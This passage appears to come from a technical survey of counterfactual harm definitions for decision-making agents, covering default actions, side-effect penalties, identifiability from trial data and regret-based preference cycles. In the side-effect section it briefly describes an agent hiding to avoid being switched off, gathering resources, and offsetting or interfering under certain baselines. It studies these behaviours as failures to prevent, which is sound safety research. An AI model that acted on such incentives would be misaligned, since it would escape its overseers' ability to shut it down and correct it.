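Richens and colleagues let the person using the definition choose the default. They compare the question "was this harmful?" to "was this treatment effective?", which also has no answer until someone specifies the alternative. Suppose a patient dies untreated. If clinical guidelines required the doctor to give treatment 1, treatment 1 is the natural default, and the doctor harmed the patient by doing nothing. If the only person present was a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing, and the passer-by failed to help the patient but did not harm him. The default reflects what people are entitled to expect from the agent, so a designer cannot determine it from the data.

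Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that, under a definition that compares outcomes with a default action, an agent that takes the default can never cause harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has plainly harmed the patient, although by accident. But if the guidelines are the default, the definition doesn't count this as harm. Richens and colleagues answer that someone asking about the drug's harm should use giving no treatment as the default. This works, but one agent may then need different defaults for different questions.

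Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, which is a level of well-being that need not result from any action. In their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default utility and the action caused that outcome in place of a better one. They tested this definition on cases that had troubled philosophers.

One group of cases involves failing to help. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. There is no harm if the default utility is Robin's well-being without clubs, but if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, the default is higher and there is harm. Similarly, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects them. Beckers and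 colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, but it means an agent needs different defaults in different places, even when its actions and their results are the same.

Other cases involve outcomes that would have happened anyway. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died anyway, so under a simple comparison the heart attack did no harm. Beckers and colleagues similarly describe a military drone that has to choose an action and bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when a rebel group was about to kill everyone there. If the drone is penalized only for the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived, it receives no penalty for these deaths.

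Their remedy is to ask what would have happened without the heart attack while holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. He would then have lived, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by counting only an action's direct effects and ignoring its effects on what others do. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller change the verdict by choosing which effects to count.

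Richens and colleagues respond with a case in which holding facts fixed gives the wrong answer. An officer can try to rescue his drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier. Yet the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Neither method gives the right answer in every case unless someone decides which facts or effects to hold fixed. A designer can do that for a few foreseeable cases, such as deaths that another party was about to cause, but not for every situation an agent may meet.

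The verdict also depends on which actions are available. A self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob, less than a collision would have. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, its manufacturer can argue that doing nothing would have been worse. Bob argues that the car could also have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. Beckers and colleagues distinguish harm from strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. Hitting the fence did strict harm only if alerting Bob was an option. If the default action is doing nothing, however, hitting the fence is a benefit whether or not the car could have alerted Bob.

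### How the two definitions measure harm

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition of when an action does harm to cover how much harm it does. The amount is how far the outcome's utility falls below the default utility or the utility of the best outcome another action would have produced, whichever is lower. With survival as the default, they calculate that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the figures are zero and 10 per cent.

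In 20 per cent of cases, treatment 1 has no effect and the patient dies. Treatment 2 would have cured four fifths of these patients, which gives the 16 per cent. Everyone killed by treatment 2 counts as harmed, including those who would have died of the disease anyway. Richens and colleagues object that this compares treatment 1 with the best treatment for each patient, which the doctor cannot know. They point out that in medicine a drug's harms are usually described by comparison with a placebo.

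This measure is close to regret, except that the best available outcome is capped at the default utility. Suppose the default utility in the three-action table is 3. In each state, some action yields at least 3, so an action's harm is the amount by which its outcome falls below 3. The expected harm is 0.5 for A, zero for B and 1.5 for C, and the agent switches from A to B once w exceeds 1. The score no longer depends on the other actions' outcomes, so the penalty is an ordinary aversion to bad results, which a standard utility can express. Comparisons between actions are needed only in states where every action yields less than the default utility.

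Both definitions also need a way to add up harm to different people. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that both harm 1,000 people out of 100,000 by one unit each. By a simple sum, the policies are equally harmful, even if one harms people at random and the other harms only members of a poor minority.

### Who should set the default

In medicine, the existing standard of care is often an obvious default. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare a new treatment with it when several treatments are available, but they argue that ranking treatments by this kind of harm can lead to a cycle. They prefer to call a treatment harmful only if its average utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. An agent using this definition would again compare treatments by expected utility, which cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

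Where custom doesn't determine the default, someone who stands to gain from the choice may want to make it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for an AI agent's side effects according to how much worse they are than those of a safe default. Under this proposal, a contract specifies the default in advance, because an operator who could choose it after seeing the charge would pick whichever one made the charge smallest. For each action the agent intends, the default is the available action that serves the same purpose and commits the agent to the least in the outside world.

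For any harm penalty, it is sensible to fix the default action before seeing the scores. In the three-action table, whoever chooses the default after seeing the scores can get the agent to take any of the three actions. Fixing the default beforehand stops people from choosing it to suit the result they want, though it may still be the wrong default.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in AI safety faced a similar problem when they tried to stop agents from causing damage that their designers had forgotten to forbid. A robot rewarded for reaching the far side of a room may knock over a vase on the way, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can't list everything the robot should leave alone, so the designer penalises change in general.

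Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures change by its effect on what the agent could still achieve. The designer supplies several auxiliary goals as well as the main one. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(a) be the total reward the agent could collect from now on if it took action a and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between acting and doing nothing:

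penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

The agent maximises its main reward minus w × penalty(a) / scale. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a natural scale, the size of the rewards attainable if the agent does nothing. With this division, the designer's choice of units for the auxiliary goals does not matter.

Suppose a robot that does nothing could still earn 10 on one auxiliary goal and 8 on another. If it takes a shortcut and breaks the vase, it could still earn 10 on the first but only 2 on the second. The penalty is 8 − 2 = 6 and the scale is 10 + 8 = 18, so with w = 3 the robot loses 3 × 6/18 = 1. It takes the shortcut only if that is worth more than 1 in main reward.

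Unlike a harm penalty, this penalty applies to gains as well as losses in what the agent could achieve. An agent that someone is about to switch off could achieve far more by hiding than by being switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. Penalizing gains too gives the agent less reason to hide or to gather resources.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that agents behaved conservatively and still did their tasks even when the auxiliary goals were randomly generated, probably because an irreversible change affects how well an agent can achieve many different goals. The tests took place in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares, where doing nothing is simple and usually safe. They therefore provide little evidence about whether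 the penalty works in environments where doing nothing is dangerous.

### What to compare with over time

An agent that acts repeatedly needs a comparator, or baseline, that covers more than one moment. Researchers have tried three.

| Baseline | What the agent compares with | Unwanted incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | To prevent changes that the agent did not cause |
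| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | To undo its own good effects |
| Stepwise inaction | What would follow if the agent did nothing at this step | To ignore damage that doing nothing would also cause |

A household robot that uses the starting-state baseline may stop people from eating the food in the fridge, because the fridge was full when the robot started. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls this interference.

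The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the food would have gone even if the robot had never acted. But suppose the robot's task is to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so it counts as a side effect for as long as it stays intact. The robot may rescue the vase, collect its reward and then throw the vase away, which is called offsetting.

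Stepwise inaction restarts the comparison at each step. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no incentive to break it. For the same reason, it has no incentive to clean up damage it did earlier. This baseline also fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If a self-driving car is on a bend, doing nothing means running off the road, so the agent gets no penalty for it. If the penalty counts change in both directions, the agent is even penalized for steering safely round the bend.

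*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests "following the road" as the default for a car, but adds that such a default is difficult to define without referring to the task. These penalties were appealing because a designer would not have to write down what matters in each task. A designer who has to specify safe driving to define the baseline has already done much of that work. Stepwise inaction is the best of the three baselines when the agent can safely stop at any moment. When it can't, the designer needs a default policy, which specifies an action for every situation.

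*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) describes a harm penalty that applies over many steps. At each step, the penalty is a weight times the probability that the patient's immediate outcome is worse than it would have been under the default. The default can be a fixed action or the action that a reference policy would take. The penalty reflects how often harm happens but not how severe it is, and it doesn't directly count harm that appears only at later steps.

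They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic records of HIV patients, each covering 60 months and four possible drug combinations. One combination was the default, so "harm" meant doing worse than on that combination, not worse than without treatment. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. Policies that penalised harm had average outcomes between 4.90 and 5.70 and harm rates between 0.065 and 0.130. Penalising harm therefore cut the harm rate by between half and three quarters, and lowered the average outcome by between 6 and 19 per cent.

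This is a much larger sacrifice than in the aripiprazole experiment, which suggests that designers can't count on reducing harm with only a small sacrifice. The harm rates also depend on an assumed correlation between a patient's outcomes under different drugs, which cannot be estimated from the data. Li and colleagues tried correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For the policy that ignored harm, they report exactly the same harm rate at all three values, although their formula for harm depends on the correlation. The size of the reduction in harm is therefore uncertain.

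### Wanting to make a difference

An agent may also compare its actions with doing nothing because it wants to make a difference. A donor might judge a charity by how much better the world is with her gift than without it. If she averages these differences, she ranks charities the same way as expected utility does. She may rank them differently if she is averse to risk in the difference she makes, for example because she dreads making things worse.

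The philosophers Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill criticise this attitude in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024). They argue that a benevolent person wants the world to be better, and that aversion to risk in the difference one makes can conflict with that wish. An example with two equally likely states shows how.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | Difference from doing nothing | Expected utility |
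|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 5 |
| Safe project | 11 | 1 | +1 and +1 | 6 |
| Bold project | 2 | 12 | −8 and +12 | 7 |

The bold project offers an even chance of 12 or 2, and the safe project offers an even chance of 11 or 1. Anyone who cares only about how good the world turns out to be should choose the bold project, however much they dislike risk. But in state 1 the bold project yields 8 less than doing nothing, so its expected shortfall is 4. Its harm-penalised score is 7 − 4w, while the safe project's is 6, so an agent whose w is above 0.25 chooses the safe project.

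The agent makes this choice because it ignores the risk that is already present if it does nothing. The harm-averse assistant left Alice's investment in place for the same reason. Ignoring the risk seemed reasonable in that case, since Alice had chosen to take it, but here it leads the agent to pick a prospect that is worse at every level of luck. One could still defend the safe project if the bold one would kill particular people in state 1 who would otherwise have lived, because they could complain that the agent had harmed them. If nobody has such a complaint, it is hard to see what the agent gains by giving up the better prospect.

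Greaves and colleagues also show that agents with this attitude can defeat their own aims as a group. Suppose a second agent has a safe project that adds 1 in both states and a bold project that adds 12 in state 1 and loses 8 in state 2. If both agents take their bold projects, they add 4 in total in either state. But each bold project is risky on its own, so if each agent has a w above 0.25, both take their safe projects and add only 2 in total. A designer who runs many copies of one agent can avoid this by applying the penalty to the combined effect of all the copies rather than to each copy separately.

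## Estimating what the other actions would have yielded

To apply a harm penalty, an agent must know how often an action leaves people worse off than the default would have. Even a perfect randomised trial cannot show this, because it gives the marginal distribution of outcomes under each action but not the joint distribution of outcomes across actions.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if it has the same value in every population that would produce the same data. A trial can identify the survival rate under a drug, but not the share of patients who die with the drug but would have lived without it, even if more patients enroll.

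An agent that learns from its own past choices may have even less information. If it has always treated the sickest patients, it has no records of how such patients do without treatment. Koch and Imai therefore assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, every treatment had some chance of being chosen and the choice was unrelated to how the patient would respond. A randomized trial meets both conditions by design.

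Some agents can observe what the other actions would have yielded. An investor's choice between two large funds hardly affects what either one returns, so she can look up both returns afterwards and estimate their joint distribution from past data. A doctor or a judge cannot do this, because the outcome of the action they didn't choose never happens.

### Two games of Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) use a simple example in *Russian roulette* to show what can go wrong. A player has to fire one of two guns at himself. His probability of surviving is 5/6 with gun 0, the status quo, and 6/7 with gun 1, so he should switch.

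Suppose an agent chooses a gun for the player and follows the principle of doing no harm. It scores a switch from gun 0 to gun 1 at +0.5 if the switch saves the player and at −1 if it kills him. Gelman and Mikhaeil assume that the two guns' results are independent, which gives these probabilities.

| With gun 0 | With gun 1 | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
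| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |

The expected score for switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the agent keeps the gun that is more likely to kill the player. Gelman and Mikhaeil say this "makes no sense".

The independence assumption also matters. Let k be the probability that the player would live with gun 0 but die with gun 1. Gun 1's survival rate is 1/42 higher, so the probability that it saves him must be k + 1/42. The expected score for switching is then

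0.5 × (k + 1/42) − k = 1/84 − k/2

Gun 1 kills one player in seven, so k can be anything from 0 to 1/7. The score therefore ranges from +1/84 to −5/84, and the agent switches only if k is below 1/42.

To see what k means physically, suppose the player draws a ticket, numbered from 1 to 42, that determines whether each gun would fire. Gun 0 fires on tickets 1 to 7.

| Gun 1 fires on tickets | Saved by switching | Killed by switching | Score for switching | Agent's choice |
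|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1/42 | 0 | +1/84 | Gun 1 |
| 1 and 8 to 12 | 6/42 | 5/42 | −4/84 | Gun 0 |
| 8 to 13 | 7/42 | 6/42 | −5/84 | Gun 0 |

The middle row has the same probabilities as independent guns. Each gun gives the player the same chance of survival in all three rows, so if nobody sees the tickets, no number of games could show which row is correct. The agent's choice depends on a fact that it cannot learn and that doesn't affect the player's chance of survival. If the agent gave equal weight to saving and killing, k would cancel and the score would be 1/42 in every row.

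### The same numbers in a bail hearing

Koch and colleagues reply that a utility that looks absurd in one setting can be reasonable in another. They apply the same numbers to a judge who must either release an arrestee or set cash bail, which may mean detention before trial. Of all arrestees, 5/6 (83 per cent) would not be rearrested for a new crime if released, compared with 6/7 (86 per cent) under cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14 per cent of arrestees and causes one for 12 per cent.

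Under the asymmetric utility, the judge releases the arrestee even though this leads to slightly more rearrests. Koch and colleagues think this is defensible because a judge may care more about avoiding the harms of coercive state intervention than achieving its benefits. They note that legal scholars and the US Supreme Court have discussed this trade-off between liberty and public safety.

The example shows that choosing the action with the lower success rate can be reasonable, but it is less convincing as a reason to use a counterfactual utility. Koch and colleagues point out that a standard utility can also favour action 0 if it subtracts an amount for taking action 1. Here the judge would release the arrestee if the amount subtracted for bail were more than 1/42 of the value of preventing a rearrest. Such a judge needs to know only the two rearrest rates. To justify using the joint distribution,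 one has to argue that people whom bail pushes into crime, perhaps because they lost their jobs in detention, have a special complaint against the judge.

Even then, the judge doesn't know how many such people there are. The 12 per cent figure comes from the independence assumption, which is doubtful here because the same circumstances may make someone likely to be rearrested under either decision. If bail causes a rearrest for fewer than 1 in 42 arrestees, the same utility favours bail.

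### Choosing within bounds

An agent can accept that the joint distribution is unknown and work out every value of the score that fits the data. In the earlier drug example, 60 of 100 patients survive with the drug and 50 without it. The drug could kill anywhere from 0 to 40 patients who would otherwise have lived. If each death the drug causes counts twice as much as each life it saves, its score is between +10 and −30.

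Ang Li and Judea Pearl have derived bounds of this kind. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy with the best worst case within the bounds, a method Koch and colleagues describe. In the roulette example, switching scores −5/84 at worst and staying scores zero, so the agent stays with the deadlier gun. Minimax regret leads to the same choice, because staying can forgo at most 1/84 while switching can lose 5/84. Under the worst-case rule, the agent doesn't have to assume independence, but the rule still produces the result that Gelman and Mikhaeil object to.

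The agent could instead switch only when every value within the bounds favours switching. It would then keep whichever gun it already had, because neither the switch from gun 0 to gun 1 nor the reverse meets that condition. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that relying on bounds can be too cautious and may not produce a recommendation, especially when there are many treatments to compare.

Sawant and Stensrud give an example with more than two outcomes. In their hypothetical trial, one sixth of tuberculosis patients die without treatment and the rest keep a latent infection. With strong antibiotics, half the patients are cured with some side effects, and the other half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which is worse than a latent infection but better than death. Every cured patient benefits, because a cure is better than either result without treatment. Patients who develop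 the resistant disease benefit only if they would otherwise have died. Anywhere from none to all of the one sixth who would have died could be in this group, so between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients benefit from treatment and the rest are harmed.

The antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment if harm and benefit have equal weight, and worse if harm counts for more than twice as much as benefit. For any weight in between, the trial data are not enough to determine which option is better. A designer would probably consider these intermediate weights first, since they express a moderate aversion to harm.

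The agent can narrow the bounds by calculating them separately for patients with different ages or medical histories, which helps if these characteristics predict outcomes well. Sawant and Stensrud think this approach is more promising when there are only two possible outcomes. Researchers can also narrow the bounds by assuming that patients who do well under one treatment tend to do well under another. This is often plausible, because healthier people have better prospects under either treatment, but no experiment can test it.

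The strongest common assumption is that treatment never makes anyone worse off. This sets k to zero in the roulette example and makes the score +1/84. Koch and Imai prove a more general version. If there are only two outcomes, and the actions can be ordered so that a later action never does worse than an earlier one for anybody, the data identify the expected value of every counterfactual utility. But a designer who wants to know how many people a drug kills can't reasonably make this assumption, because it implies that the drug kills nobody.

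### Scores that a trial can identify

Koch and Imai take a different approach and ask which counterfactual utilities need only the marginal distributions. Let Y(k) be the outcome that action k would produce. They call a utility additive if the score for taking action d has the form

h(all outcomes) + Σₖ fₖ(d, Y(k))

Each term fₖ depends on the action taken and on the outcome of one action, k. The term h may combine the outcomes in any way, but it cannot depend on which action the agent takes.

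The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the agent can average each fₖ using action k's marginal distribution alone. It cannot calculate the average of h, which may depend on the joint distribution. But h is the same for every action, so it cancels when the agent compares two actions. Additivity is therefore enough for an agent to rank its actions from trial data.

Koch and Imai prove that additivity is also necessary for a score to be identifiable. For any utility that is not additive, there are two populations that would produce identical data but have different gaps in expected score between some pair of policies. For example, suppose that in one population half the patients live and half die whatever the doctor does, while in another the drug saves half and kills half. A trial would show 50 per cent survival with and without the drug in both populations, so an identifiable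 score must give the drug the same advantage over no treatment in both. If a death caused counts −1 and a life saved counts +0.5, the drug scores zero in the first population and −0.25 in the second, so no trial can identify this score.

The agent can know an action's expected score, and not just how it compares with the others, only if the score consists entirely of the terms fₖ. In the roulette example, for instance, if survival is worth 1, the expected regret is k for gun 1 and k + 1/42 for gun 0. The agent cannot know either figure, but it knows that gun 1's is lower by 1/42.

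A harm-penalised utility is generally not additive, because whether an action does harm depends on the combination of its outcome and the default action's. It is additive, however, if one of the two outcomes is known in advance. For example, if untreated patients all die, no treatment can kill someone who would have lived, so the agent doesn't need to estimate what would have happened without treatment.

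Koch and Imai also provide a test that a designer can run before collecting data. The designer lists the score for every action and every combination of outcomes, then checks whether a set of linear equations has a solution. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions. With two possible outcomes, three actions require 24 scores and ten require 10,240.

### Why three actions are different from two

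With only two actions, an additive utility never leads to a choice that a standard utility could not produce. Suppose a doctor scores 1 if the patient lives, minus 0.25 if the patient would have lived under the other action. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be 1 for survival and 0 for death. The score for treating minus the score for not treating is

[Y(1) − 0.25 × Y(0)] − [Y(0) − 0.25 × Y(1)] = 1.25 × [Y(1) − Y(0)]

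The doctor makes the same choice as a doctor who ignores the alternative and values survival at 1.25. The same rearrangement works for any additive utility with two actions, because each outcome's terms can be grouped into the score of the action that produces it.

With three actions, this isn't always possible. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who chooses between release, supervision and detention. They assume that detention prevents all crime. In the example, 40 per cent of arrestees would commit no crime if released, and 45 per cent would commit none under supervision. The loss is 1 for a crime, 0.03 for supervision and 0.3 for detention.

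A judge who uses only these losses has an average loss of 0.60 from release, 0.58 from supervision and 0.30 from detention, so she detains everyone. Koch and Imai add a regret for being needlessly harsh. When the judge detains someone, she adds r to the loss if he would have committed no crime when released, and another r if he would have committed none under supervision. When she supervises someone who would have committed no crime when released, she adds r/10. Each addition depends on the outcome of only one action, so the loss is still additive.

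The average loss from release is still 0.60, but the average loss is now 0.58 + 0.04r from supervision and 0.30 + 0.85r from detention. The judge detains if r is below about 0.35, supervises if r is between about 0.35 and 0.5, and releases if r is above 0.5. She can calculate all this from the two crime rates without knowing whether the people who are safe under supervision are the same people who are safe when released.

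Changing the release figure shows why no standard utility can replace this loss. Let r be 0.4, and suppose that the share of arrestees who would commit no crime if released falls from 40 to 20 per cent, while outcomes under supervision and detention stay the same.

| Action | Loss if 40 per cent are safe when released | Loss if 20 per cent are safe when released |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.600 | 0.800 |
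| Supervise | 0.596 | 0.588 |
| Detain | 0.640 | 0.560 |
| Choice | Supervise | Detain |

The judge switches from supervision to detention. Under a standard utility, each of those actions would have the same score in both columns, because its own outcomes do not change. Her switch is easy to defend, because detention is less likely to be needless when more arrestees would offend if released.

Under the additive loss, unlike any standard loss, the weight on an unchosen outcome varies with the action taken. The fact that someone would have been safe if released adds 0.4 to the loss if the judge detains him, but only 0.04 if she supervises him. Koch and Imai describe the loss as measuring both how difficult a decision was and how well it turned out, because the loss is larger when more of the other actions would also have worked.

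Additivity rules out penalties that depend on two uncertain outcomes at once. Suppose the judge wants to add such a penalty, p, when she releases someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, or supervises someone who commits a crime that he would not have committed if released. With the original 40 per cent and with r and p both at 0.5, the expected loss is 0.625 + 0.5k for release, 0.6 + 0.5k for supervision and 0.725 for detention, where k is now the share of arrestees who would offend only under supervision. The judge should supervise if k is below 0.25 and detain if it is above. The crime rates allow any k from 0 to 0.4, so she can't tell whether to supervise or detain.

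An additive utility can therefore reflect the complaint of someone the judge detained for no reason, but it cannot give more weight to causing a death than to saving a life. The theorem does not help a designer whose main concern is the second kind of asymmetry.

### Averaging before comparing

To keep the asymmetry but avoid the roulette result, Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating each player's outcome as random, rather than as fixed by a hidden fact about whether a given gun would kill him. The agent first averages over this randomness, which gives survival probabilities of 5/6 and 6/7, and then compares the guns. Switching raises the player's chance of survival by 1/42, so it scores 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84 and the agent switches.

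Gelman and Mikhaeil don't recommend this in every case. Suppose a snakebite is fatal without an antidote. The old antidote fails for the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails for the 1/7 who have a different, independent condition. The doctor cannot test for either condition and must choose one antidote for everybody. The survival rates are the same as in roulette, but here particular people whom the old antidote would have saved would die if given the new one. Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore compare outcomes person by person, which gives −1/21 and favours the old antidote.

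Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that the right method depends on why the designer wanted an asymmetric utility. Knowing whether outcomes are random or fixed is not enough to choose a method. In another of their examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could arrange to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome is fixed, but the customers it would lose do not differ in any relevant way from the others. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to average first here too.

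Koch and colleagues object that "averaging first" doesn't specify a single rule. The original score is defined only for a player who definitely lives or definitely dies, and there are infinitely many ways to extend it to probabilities. Three of them follow, where p₀ and p₁ are the survival probabilities with guns 0 and 1.

| Score for switching | Value at 5/6 and 6/7 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Half of any rise in survival, minus the whole of any fall | +1/84 | Gun 1 |
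| +0.5 if p₁ is higher, −1 if p₀ is higher | +0.5 | Gun 1 |
| 0.5 × (1 − p₀) × p₁ − p₀ × (1 − p₁) | −1/21 | Gun 0 |

All three versions match the original score when the probabilities are 0 or 1. Koch and colleagues attribute the second to Gelman and Mikhaeil, whose own calculation uses the first. The third is equivalent to assuming that the guns are independent, and it brings back the result they wanted to avoid. Gelman and Mikhaeil defined their score in terms of differences in utility, so the first version is a natural choice for them. A designer who starts with a table of payoffs would have to choose a version and justify the choice.

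Koch and colleagues' other, more damaging objection is that under either of the first two versions, the agent always picks the gun with the higher survival rate, so it no longer gives extra weight to deaths caused. The extra weight matters only if the designer divides people into groups, averages within each group, and makes one decision for all of them. The choice then depends on how finely the designer divides them. Suppose a drug raises survival by 20 percentage points in one half of the patients and lowers it by 15 in the other half. If the designer treats the halves as separate groups, the drug scores ½ × 0.5 × 20 − ½ × 15 = −2.5, so the agent withholds it. If the designer treats all the patients as one group, the drug raises survival by 2.5 points and scores +1.25, so the agent gives it.

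### Interventionist harm

Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition of harm that compares only a treatment's average utility with the standard treatment's. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud call it "interventionist harm". This definition avoids the problem because a trial identifies both averages, so no bounds are needed.

Under this definition, the agent never chooses the deadlier gun unless it has another reason to, such as cost. It can also detect harm to men or to older patients if it calculates separate averages for those groups, but it cannot detect harm to people whose recorded characteristics don't distinguish them from others.

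The verdict depends heavily on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud score the tuberculosis outcomes on several scales that all rank them in the same order. On one scale, antibiotics and no treatment both average 3.5. On another, antibiotics average 6 and no treatment about 4.2, while on a third they average 5 and about 6.7. Antibiotics are therefore neutral, beneficial or harmful, depending on how much worse death is than a resistant infection. Patients and doctors can discuss that question, but discussion can't reveal how many people a drug has killed who would otherwise have lived.

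### What a causal model or simulator can add

An agent with a model of how its actions cause outcomes might be able to calculate what the other actions would have yielded. In Pearl's approach, a structural causal model has an equation for each variable that determines its value from its causes. Some of these causes are background conditions that the agent cannot control. To find a counterfactual outcome, the agent keeps the background conditions as they were, changes the action and solves the equations again.

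Experiments don't determine a model's equations. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) describes the simplest case, where one two-valued variable affects another. A hidden background condition determines whether the effect copies the cause, does the opposite, always happens or never happens. These correspond to the responders, harmed, always survivors and never survivors in the medical example. Many different mixtures of the four fit the same experimental results, so an agent that fits a model to trial data is left with the same bounds as before. A model can narrow the bounds only if its equations come from another source, such as knowledge of how a drug works.

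Philosophers and statisticians also disagree about whether a correct answer always exists. Pearl assumes that some deterministic model is true even if nobody knows it. The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that often no realistic deterministic model exists, and that counterfactual claims are then meaningless. Beckers agrees with Dawid that such models may not exist, but argues that counterfactuals can still have probabilities. He argues that if a model includes every cause of an outcome, any randomness that remains under one action must be independent of the randomness under another.

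This would give the agent a definite joint distribution. If the spin of each gun is truly random, for example, the results are independent and the score for switching is −1/21. The agent then knows the probabilities it needs, but still chooses the deadlier gun. Beckers accepts that it can be very hard to establish that a model includes every cause, but he thinks it is possible for systems people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. That excludes most decisions about patients or arrestees.

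An agent with a simulator can run it once for each action from the same starting point. If the simulated system is deterministic and the simulator copies it exactly, the agent can observe both outcomes and has no identification problem. But if the simulator uses random numbers to stand in for causes it doesn't model, the comparison depends on how the program uses those numbers. Suppose two programs simulate the roulette game by drawing a number from 1 to 42, and gun 0 fires on 1 to 7 in both. Gun 1 fires on 1 to 6 in the first program and on 8 to 13 in the second. Both programs reproduce the survival rates exactly, but an agent that reuses the same draw for both guns would switch guns under the first program and keep gun 0 under the second. Checking against real survival rates can't distinguish the two programs, so the designer has to find out whether the shared random numbers correspond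 to anything the two actions really have in common.

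## Checking for preference cycles and effects of unchosen options

A designer who knows the joint distribution of outcomes can compute every score described so far, but the agent's choices may still be inconsistent. The designer can find most of these problems with a few small tables.

### Three actions with the same prospects

Suppose there are three equally likely states and three actions, and that utility is proportional to money.

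| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Z | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each action has an equal chance of yielding 0, 1 or 3, so an expected-utility agent is indifferent between them. Suppose a regret-theory agent weighs differences with Q(d) = d³. X yields 1 less than Y in state 1, 2 less in state 2 and 3 more in state 3. The weighted total is (−1 − 8 + 27)/3 = +6, so the agent prefers X to Y. The differences between Y and Z are −2, +3 and −1, and those between Z and X are +3, −1 and −2. These are the same three numbers in a different order, so both totals are also +6. The agent therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

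The cycle appears whenever Q(3) is larger than Q(1) + Q(2), not only with an extreme choice of Q such as cubing. With the exponent of about 1.5 that Bleichrodt and colleagues measured, Q(3) is 5.2 and the sum is 3.8. If Q(3) is smaller than the sum, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. This happens with an agent that prefers whichever action is more likely to turn out better. As in Condorcet's voting paradox, with states in place of voters, Y beats X in two of the three states, Z beats Y in two, and X beats Z in two.

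The test needs more than two states if the states are equally likely. With only two, a regret-theory agent ranks every pair of actions as an expected-utility agent does, because the larger of two opposing differences determines the preference whatever the shape of Q. The earlier table of A, B and C would therefore reveal no cycle.

People show such cycles too. *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2021) describes an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden that used three states with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. One option paid 18 in the first state only, another paid 8 in the first two states, and a third paid 4 in all three. A significant number of subjects preferred the 18 to the 4, the 4 to the 8, and the 8 to the 18. Regret theory with an exponent of 1.5 predicts this cycle if, for example, payments of 4, 8 and 18 are worth 1, 1.75 and 3.45 units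 of utility.

Bikhchandani and Segal prove that an agent that averages Q over the states and is not an expected-utility agent has preference cycles among options arbitrarily close to any given option, as well as among options that are far apart. A designer therefore can't assume that cycles arise only in contrived choices. One can build a cycle near a given payoff by adding a very probable state in which all three actions yield that payoff.

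They also doubt that experiments with small prizes show how people make large investments, since people may think harder when more is at stake. But an agent with a fixed Q uses the same rule whatever the stakes. If Q is the cube, multiplying every payoff by a thousand does not remove the cycle.

### Charging a fee for each trade

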